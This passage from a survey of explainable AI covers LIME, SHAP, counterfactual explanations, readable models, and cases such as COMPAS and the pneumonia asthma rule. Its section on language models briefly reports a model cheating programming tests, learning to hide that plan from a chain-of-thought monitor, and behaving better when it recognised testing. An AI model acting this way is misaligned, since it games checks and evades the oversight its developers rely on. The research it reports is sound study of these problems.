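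LIME can fail if the simple model is too simple or describes the input in the wrong terms. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains images by hiding patches of them, but the overall colour does not depend on any one patch. The researchers suggest reporting how well the simple model fits, so that users know when to be careful. LIME's use of random variants is another difficulty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines the uncertainty this introduces, and Xiong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list variable results among LIME's drawbacks.

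### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

LIME's designers chose the closeness weights by judgement, and different weights can give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a way to score inputs that did not depend on such choices. They based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for one person.

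Take a loan model with two inputs, income and debt. The figures below give the model's expected probability of approving one applicant, depending on which of the applicant's details it has:

| What the model knows | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.30 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.10 |

The applicant's details lower the probability from 0.50 to 0.10, a fall of 0.40. How much of the fall is due to income depends on the order in which the details arrive. If income comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.30, a change of −0.20. If debt comes first, income then lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.10, a change of −0.30. SHAP takes the average:

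- Income: ½ × (−0.20) + ½ × (−0.30) = −0.25
- Debt: ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × (−0.20) = −0.15

The two attributions add up to −0.40, the full fall in the model's output. On their own, income and debt would lower the output by 0.20 and 0.10. The remaining 0.10 arises because a low income lowers this model's output more when the applicant also has debts. SHAP splits that 0.10 equally between the two attributions, so an applicant who saw only the attributions would not learn that the combination mattered.

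The general formula does the same for any number of inputs. If F is the set of all inputs and v(S) is the expected prediction when the model knows only the inputs in the set S, the attribution for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is the change when i is added to S. With two inputs, there are two such sets, and the share is ½ for each.

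Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain predictions in at least three earlier methods. Lundberg and Lee's contribution was to show that these methods, LIME and two techniques for neural networks all produce the same kind of explanation, a sum of one score per input. They then proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores add up to the model's actual prediction, starting from the average.
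- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes more, or the same amount, whatever the other inputs are, its score does not go down.

LIME's usual settings can break the first or third condition. Lundberg and Lee also worked out which weights make LIME's fitting procedure produce Shapley values, which gives a practical way to estimate them. Calculating them exactly soon becomes impractical because the number of input sets doubles with each extra input, and a model with 20 inputs has more than a million.

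The proof starts from the probabilities in the table, but engineers have to decide how to calculate them, because most models cannot run with an input missing. To find the 0.30 for "income only", an engineer could average the predictions for real people with a similar income. Those people may also tend to have more debt, so income's score would include some of the effect of debt. Even an input that the model never uses, such as a postcode, could receive a nonzero score because it is correlated with one that the model does use. The engineer could instead combine the applicant's income with debts drawn from everyone in the data. This avoids the problem but creates unrealistic cases, as TREPAN did. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the first way and use the second as an approximation. Both versions satisfy the three conditions, but they can give different explanations for the same applicant.

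### Counterfactual explanations

Someone who learns that income contributed −0.25 to a refusal does not know how much more they would need to earn. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and argued that people could do all three without understanding the model's internal logic.

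Suppose the applicant in the SHAP example earns £22,000 and owes £9,000, and the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.50. By trying different values in the model, the lender might find this counterfactual: "If your income had been £34,000, we would have approved your loan." It might also find that paying off the whole debt would raise the probability only to 0.45. The applicant could not have worked out either fact from the scores of −0.25 and −0.15.

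To find a counterfactual automatically, a computer searches for an altered applicant, x′, that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is small when the model's output for the altered applicant, f(x′), is close to the desired output, y′. The second part is the distance between the altered applicant and the real one, x. The computer gradually raises λ, which gives the first part more weight, until it finds an x′ whose output is close enough to y′.

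The result depends heavily on how the designers measure distance, since they must decide whether £1,000 of income is a bigger change than one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding the results. If incomes typically differ from the median by £8,000, a rise of £8,000 counts as one unit. This measure also tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which are easier to read.

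Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With an ordinary measure of distance, the counterfactual for one student raised a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, which is impossible. With the adjusted measure, it kept the student's grades the same and changed the exam score to 34.9. For the two black students in the published examples, the counterfactuals that reached an average predicted grade raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white. This was clear evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, though a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

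A correctly calculated counterfactual is faithful in a narrow sense, since it shows what the model would have done with different inputs. But the applicant may be unable to make the change, or may change something else by doing so. A new job could raise the applicant's income to £34,000 but reset the number of years with the same employer, which the lender may also count. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such links between inputs, because building an accurate causal model is difficult and checking for errors in the data does not require one. Confalonieri and colleagues describe later methods that offer people several different counterfactuals and exclude changes they could not make, such as to their place of birth. Rudin adds that the smallest change differs from person to person and depends on circumstances that are not in the lender's database.

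These methods answer different questions about the same loan model:

| Method | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Rule or tree extraction | What short set of rules comes close to the model's decisions overall? |
| Partial dependence plot | How does the chance of approval change with income, averaged over all applicants? |
| LIME | Which details matter most for applicants very similar to this one? |
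| SHAP | How much of this applicant's fall from 0.50 to 0.10 is due to income, and how much to debt? |
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have been enough for this applicant to get the loan? |

Like MYCIN's traces, these methods leave out the justification for a decision. None of them can show the applicant whether a £22,000 income is a good reason to refuse a loan.

### Models that are readable from the start

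Some researchers thought it was a mistake to build a black box and then try to explain it. Statisticians had been developing models that people could read directly since the 1980s. Bau describes two kinds that are still in wide use. One is the decision tree. The other is the generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age) + …

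A person can look at the income curve and see exactly what the model does with income, whereas a partial dependence plot only describes an average. However, a simple additive model cannot represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs. In the loan example, income alone lowered the probability by 0.20 and debt alone by 0.10, so a model that only added the two effects would arrive at 0.20 for this applicant, not 0.10. Designers can add a term for a particular pair of inputs, but each added term gives the reader more to study.

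Rudin made the best-known case for using readable models in important decisions. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, Rudin argues, nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation can also predict a model's output accurately while giving the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through those correlations. The question is hard to settle because the company that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret.

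As an alternative, Rudin offers a complete model that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

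According to Rudin, these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, although COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, well over half of questionnaires that long will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises:

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, CORELS keeps an extra rule only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. LIME also minimises error plus complexity, but it measures error as the difference between the simple model's predictions and the black box's, while CORELS measures error against actual outcomes. CORELS makes its decisions with these rules, so printing them gives a faithful trace, much as it did with MYCIN.

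A readable model can still be a bad one. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man in the data, including those with no prior offences. A judge may find that unacceptable, and a defendant's lawyer can see the rule and object to it. If the formula were secret, neither could be sure that it contained such a rule.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how easily it can be explained. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. A diagram in the announcement of a US defence research programme showed accuracy falling steadily as models became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the diagram was not based on data, and calls the general trade-off a myth.

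Rudin's claim mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or number of past offences. Rudin argues that when such data is carefully prepared, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods Rudin's team tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more than switching methods did.

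The heart disease results from the 1990s are weaker evidence against Rudin than the neural network's lead of 13.5 percentage points over C4.5's readable tree suggests. TREPAN's tree was also readable, had fewer tests than C4.5's, and came within 2.7 points of the network, so most of the gap came from how C4.5 built its tree rather than from a limit on small trees. Rudin blames large, inaccurate trees on the way older programs choose one test at a time and never reconsider. Still, nobody would have found TREPAN's tree without first training the network, which remained slightly better.

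Matching COMPAS also does not prove that three rules can match a powerful machine learning model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. However, Rudin cites other studies in which readable and complex methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

The evidence favours complex models for images and language. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, although some networks can be made partly readable without losing accuracy. No short list of rules can translate a document or hold a conversation, and Bau notes that decision trees were already falling behind less readable methods in language tasks as the amount of data grew in the late 1990s.

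Readable models also take more work. Finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem, and someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable. Many organisations do not employ people with the right training. Companies also have a financial reason to avoid such models, since they would find it difficult to charge for a set of rules that fits on an index card. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate a readable model would have been. People could then at least compare the two models' accuracy for the decision in question, instead of arguing about accuracy in general.

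### Combining networks with rules

Neural-symbolic systems are designed to combine a network's ability to learn with an expert system's readable rules. In an early version, described in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik built a network from rules that experts had written, trained it on examples, and then extracted a revised set of rules that experts could read. An expert could compare the two sets to see what the network had learned.

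Confalonieri and colleagues describe newer systems in which rules extracted from a network can also be fed back into it to improve it. A system that stores explicit medical knowledge could give a specialist a technical explanation and a patient a simpler one, as Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype did in the expert-system era.

How faithful the explanation is depends on which part of the system makes the decision. If a network only recognises the shape of an organism in a microscope image and a written rule like RULE036 draws the conclusion, the rule accurately records the last step, but the recognition remains a black box. If the network makes the whole decision and the rules are derived from it afterwards, they only approximate it and have the same weaknesses as TREPAN's tree. Someone also has to write and maintain the expert knowledge, as with the older expert systems.

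### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece based on all the text so far. Users can ask it to explain an answer, and it will reply in fluent English. No earlier system gave explanations so easily or on so many subjects.

When a language model explains an answer it has already given, it writes new text. It keeps no record of its calculations that it could consult, as MYCIN did in its history tree. Suppose a lender asks a language model to assess the applicant who earns £22,000. The model recommends refusal and, when asked why, replies that the applicant's income is too low for the debt. This reason is plausible, but the model could have given it even if the applicant's postcode had decided the matter.

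Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This brings them closer to MYCIN, because they use the written steps to produce their answers. If the model writes that the applicant's debts are unusually high, that sentence can make a refusal more likely. Writing out intermediate steps also often improves answers to difficult problems.

MYCIN's trace displayed the rules that had produced its conclusion. A language model's chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer, because the network's weights produce both the written reasoning and the answer, and nothing forces the two to agree. A written step can have no effect on the answer, and the answer can depend on something the text leaves out. Researchers therefore have to test whether the text is faithful to the process that produced the answer.

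Developers still find a model's written reasoning useful for spotting problems. In March 2025, OpenAI described using one language model to read another's chain of thought during training on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught cases where the other model wrote that it planned to cheat the tests instead of solving the problem. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing about such plans, it could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Training a model to produce reassuring explanations may therefore remove the signs of problems that developers look for in them. When several AI agents share a task, the reasons for one decision may also be scattered across many exchanges.

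Other researchers study the network's internal activity. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. One common technique is to train a second network to break the activity of many units into patterns, called features, with only a few active at any time. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". They can then strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's output changes as the label would suggest. This step is important because a feature can be active without affecting the output.

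Anthropic used features in its safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The company was concerned that the model might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with that recognition, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. They could not have learned from its written answers alone how much its good behaviour depended on noticing the test.

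Reading features is slow, specialised work, and it is much more useful to a developer than to someone who has been refused a loan. The labels are also less certain than MYCIN's English phrases, because the MYCIN team designed their rule language and knew what every element meant. Researchers who label a feature are guessing from examples what a network has learned, and the feature may also respond to things they have not seen.

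## What applied fields reported about explanations in use

Organisations that used explanations adapted them to their own purposes. Online shops used them partly to persuade customers, the US Army used them to help captains learn from training exercises, and medical researchers used them to find dangerous mistakes before a model reached patients.

### Reasons for a recommendation

A recommender system predicts which products or films a customer will like. One early method, collaborative filtering, relies on the ratings of people with similar tastes. In a simple version, the prediction is an average in which more similar people count for more:

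predicted rating = Σ (similarity × rating) / Σ similarity

Suppose three people gave a film 5, 4 and 2 stars, and their similarity to the customer is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The prediction is (4.5 + 2.4 + 1.0) / 2.0, or 3.95 stars. "People like you gave this film four stars" is then a fairly faithful explanation, although it leaves out that one of them disliked it. Amazon's "customers who bought this item also bought" comes from a related method that compares products instead of people. Other systems match a product's features to the customer's earlier choices, so they can give reasons such as "because you like crime thrillers".

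Less readable methods weakened the link between the reason shown to the customer and the calculation behind the recommendation. Matrix factorisation, which became popular during Netflix's 2006–2009 prize competition, represents each customer and film with a list of numbers learned from past ratings. None of the numbers has a fixed meaning. A service can still print "because you watched" above a row of films, but the label may come from a separate program that looks for a plausible connection.

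A shop profits from a purchase even if the reason it gave for recommending the product was misleading. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney proposed a test for misleading explanations in which customers rate a book after seeing only the explanation, and again once they know more about the book. If the first rating is higher, the explanation oversold the book. In their experiment, a chart of similar customers' ratings did this. An oversold book costs the customer a few pounds, so shops have had little reason to worry about overselling.

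### The Army's training game

The survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004). The 2004 paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game in which US Army captains practised leading about 120 soldiers in urban combat. The captain gave orders to platoons, and the software divided each order into tasks for squads, small teams and individual soldiers. With so many steps between an order and the soldiers' actions, captains could feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for a defeat that was their own fault.

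The game let captains replay a mission, click on any of their soldiers and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon. During the mission, the program logged every shot, new task and change to a unit, often producing tens of thousands of records. To answer a question, it looked up the platoon's state at that point in the mission and filled in an English template. For example, the answer to a question about a platoon's mission might be that the platoon was clearing a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting.

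The program could not explain why the perimeter came first, because its task knowledge did not include the reasons for its steps. MYCIN had the same problem with its tetracycline rule. Van Lent and colleagues suggested a remedy much like Swartout's, in which the software would derive its tactics from basic principles and retrace the derivation when asked why.

Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because they exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatch was not apparent from watching the soldiers on screen, so removing the explanations hid a real software fault from the people in training.

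In a 2003 evaluation, 60% of soldiers said the game had high training value, but the evaluation did not examine the explanations. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, Lane, Core and colleagues describe a follow-up tool they were connecting to an automated tutor.

### DARPA's research programme

DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Its goal, according to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, was systems that end users can understand and "appropriately" trust. Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error.

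DARPA funded three approaches. Some teams built models that people could read directly, and others modified neural networks to learn more explainable features. A third group probed black boxes to infer a simpler model, as LIME does. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) judged that the programme concentrated on local and post-hoc explanations of deep learning. Such explanations are less suited to showing when a system fails, because that requires looking at many cases.

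By 2021 the programme's user studies had included about 12,700 people, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Turek's summary of the results for DARPA, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Turek also reported that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. The FCA's credit experiment found the reverse for two flawed refusals, so this result probably depends on the task and the explanation's content.

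Some of the programme's methods were useful without directly improving anyone's decisions. One team used explanation techniques to check whether an image classifier was using the right part of a picture, and to correct it if not. Accuracy at identifying birds rose from 82.3% to 85.0% without anyone having to read an explanation. In another study, radiologists saw example images that explained how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they understood the algorithm, but a hospital would also want to know whether their diagnoses improved.

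*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports the difficulties one participating team had with software agents that learn by trial and error. Many agents that seemed to perform well were brittle and hard to explain. Users also formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of the agents and often held on to those models.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The project's neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died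 than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The team was also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary, Rich Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might send these patients home without the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

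The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar mistakes nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive unusually aggressive care. The team decided to go ahead only with readable models, even though they were less accurate.

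In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that also included a few pairs of inputs. They used records of 14,199 patients, with 46 facts about each. The model adds a patient's score for each fact to a baseline and converts the total, s, into a probability of death:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

An average patient's total is about −2.2, which gives a probability of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that probability to at least 23%.

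This model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a doctor could see the mistake on a graph and delete or change the asthma score. The researchers found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. They also noticed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded every normal rate as zero. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, so the readable model came close to matching them.

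The records held little evidence of what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, and reading the model could not supply it, so an expert who redraws the graph has to estimate the true risk. Deleting the asthma score makes the model ignore asthma, which is still wrong if asthma is dangerous. Other inputs, such as wheezing, may also carry some of the same pattern.

Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) points out that the original model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the usual care. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. The graph is the same in both cases, and only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can see the danger.

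The case is strong evidence that a readable model can reveal a serious fault that accuracy figures don't show. It is weaker evidence that rejecting the neural networks saved lives, because the team never ran them in a trial, and the more accurate networks might have identified some high-risk patients whom the simpler model missed.

### A secret risk score

The COMPAS score for predicting rearrest was publicly disputed in 2016. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white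 defendants were arrested again.

Both sets of figures were correct. A hypothetical tool shows how this can happen when one group has a higher arrest rate:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that were right | 60% | 60% |
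| Share of people with no new arrest who had been rated high risk | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

The tool finds 60% of the people who will be arrested again in each group, and 60% of its high-risk ratings are right in each group. Innocent members of Group A are still more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship. If p is the share of a group that is arrested again, then:

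false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

Precision is the share of people rated high risk who are arrested again, and the detection rate is the share of people arrested again whom the tool had rated high risk. If the overall share of people arrested again differs between two groups, an imperfect tool cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both. Publishing the COMPAS formula would not have changed this, and courts would still have had to decide which of these rates was most important to equalize and whether arrests, which also depend on where police patrol, were a fair measure of crime.

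In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner with an almost perfect record of rehabilitation, after COMPAS gave him a high risk score. He discovered that someone had answered one of the questions wrongly. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017 that he could not show how much the error mattered, because the company kept the weights secret. A counterfactual explanation could have shown its effect on the score in minutes, by correcting the answer, running the program again and comparing the results.

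ProPublica found the difference in error rates using only the scores and the arrest records. Rodríguez needed the formula, or at least the chance to rerun the program, because a group's error rate could not show whether one person's score was wrong.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a model trained on past claims to choose which new ones to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A civil servant then reviewed the claims with the highest scores, with no information about why the model had picked them.

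The authority stopped many families' payments and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The fault could be as small as a missing signature. Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong, and some who requested their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. Families lost homes and went into debt. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

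A global explanation of the model would have shown that it used citizenship, which should have prompted someone to object years earlier. A local explanation might have helped the civil servants see when a claim scored high for a bad reason. The parents needed something simpler, such as a letter telling them which document was missing, and many could then have sent it.

But even a complete and accurate explanation would not have removed the harshest part of the policy, which made parents repay the whole benefit if they had failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill. Officials interpreted the law to require this, and the country's highest administrative court upheld their interpretation until October 2019.

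Families also came under suspicion in ways that did not involve the risk model. A separate anti-fraud team investigated entire childminding agencies, and in 2014 more than 200 families lost their benefits because they had used the same agency in Eindhoven. An explanation of the risk model would not have helped those families understand why they were selected, because officials had chosen them by other means.

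### How these cases came to light

Each case became known because of unusual circumstances. Researchers on the pneumonia project happened to be testing a readable program alongside their neural networks. Florida's public records laws gave ProPublica access to both scores and arrests. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the Dutch parents' case for years.

The asthma rule is enough by itself to refute the claim that a model with high test accuracy must be safe to use. It is harder to judge from the known cases how common such faults are. The cases may understate the number of faults, because mistakes in less accessible systems may never be found. They may also exaggerate how often reading a model reveals a fault, because readable models that contain no surprises don't become the subject of famous articles.

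### Who uses explanations at work

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from around 30 organisations. As Confalonieri and colleagues also observed, explanations mostly went to engineers, who mainly used feature attributions to check whether a model was behaving sensibly. Organisations worried that explanations might reveal private data, or that customers would mistake correlation for causation. Some found the methods too slow to run while a customer waited.

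Engineers came first for practical reasons. An engineer can discard an unhelpful attribution and check the data when a score seems odd, whereas a rejected applicant usually sees one explanation and has no way to check it. The interviews covered people the researchers could reach, mostly in organisations already interested in the subject, so proportions from the interviews are not a reliable estimate for all companies.

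Hospital staff have often had to use software that does not explain its output. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a neural network called Sepsis Watch estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Human Body Is a Black Box* (Sendak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the system's developers focused on involving clinicians in the design, testing the system locally and collecting feedback, and did not try to make the network interpretable.

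Specialist nurses watched the scores and telephoned the emergency doctors. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the system in use and found that the nurses did a lot of unplanned work to make it function. Before calling, the nurses read the patient's chart so that they could discuss the case in medical terms. In effect, they were supplying the explanation themselves. It could be medically sound and persuade the doctor to act, but like one of Rex's reconstructed accounts, it did not have to match the reasons for the network's score.

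Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. In all three, the AI tools' results often differed from the radiologists' own judgements and came without reasons, which made the radiologists less certain. In one department, they regularly took the time to work out what might have led to a tool's result, and used the results in their final judgements. In the other two, they did not, and the tools had little influence on their decisions. Both studies suggest that staff will produce their own explanations if they have the time and expertise. Staff in a benefits office with thousands of claims may not have both.

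### Safety without an explanation

Some developers count the outcomes of a system's use to argue that it is safe. Passengers do not need to understand why a driverless car changed lanes if they know how often such cars crash.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. Nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars were rear-end collisions, and the figures include crashes that were another driver's fault.

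The human rate is partly an estimate. Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, which is still large. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes. The researchers had to read crash reports one by one and judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. The comparison is also difficult because driverless cars often travel empty and so carry fewer people who could be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).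 Waymo is the only company that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors.

Neither comparison includes freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, after three cars had driven into a closed construction area and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Changes made after similar incidents in May had evidently not fixed the problem.

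The regulator was concerned about how the cars behave in one particular situation, which a low average crash rate did not address. The state wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. Engineers would need to understand why the cars drove in, and a trace of what the cars had detected could help. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so part of the record comes from earlier versions of its cars.

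Medical trials can give stronger evidence than a comparison of crash rates, because researchers can assign people to different kinds of care at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that compared AI-supported reading with the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. According to Lund University, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

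The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The rest were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. The researchers set out to show that AI support was no worse on this measure, and they did, but the difference is too small to establish that it was better.

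Women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, so the higher detection rate is unlikely to come from a difference between the two groups. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, counts breast screening among the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. The marks on the scans were a simple kind of local explanation, since they showed radiologists where to look. But the trial tested the marks, the risk scores and the new reading arrangement together, so it does not show whether the marks made any difference.

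The result also comes from only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with a newer one on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, which would change how many scans a second radiologist reads. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who tried out a different system, made by Google, at 12 sites had to reset the score at which it raised an alarm because the new scans differed from the earlier ones.

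Outcomes are harder to count for many of the decisions that people most want explained. A crash is visible, and most missed breast cancers eventually cause symptoms. But a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a court cannot observe what a defendant it imprisoned would have done if left free. The pneumonia models had plenty of outcome data, but it came from hospitals that were already giving asthmatic patients intensive care. Researchers would have had to send some patients home to learn how safe it was to rely on the predictions for that decision.

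## Whether explanations match the model

A bank can check whether an explanation for refusing a loan matches its model, even if it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The model is a computer program, so engineers can test the explanation by altering the model or its inputs and running it again as often as they like, without human volunteers.

Researchers test faithfulness in three main ways:

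- They change the model. If the explanation stays the same when the model becomes completely different, it was not describing the model.
- They remove the inputs that the explanation calls important. The model's output should then change.
- They plant a known cause, by setting up a task in which only one thing can determine the answer, and check whether the explanation finds it.

### Scrambling the network

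In the mid-2010s, researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this could be misleading. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remained. In another, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. This network memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images.

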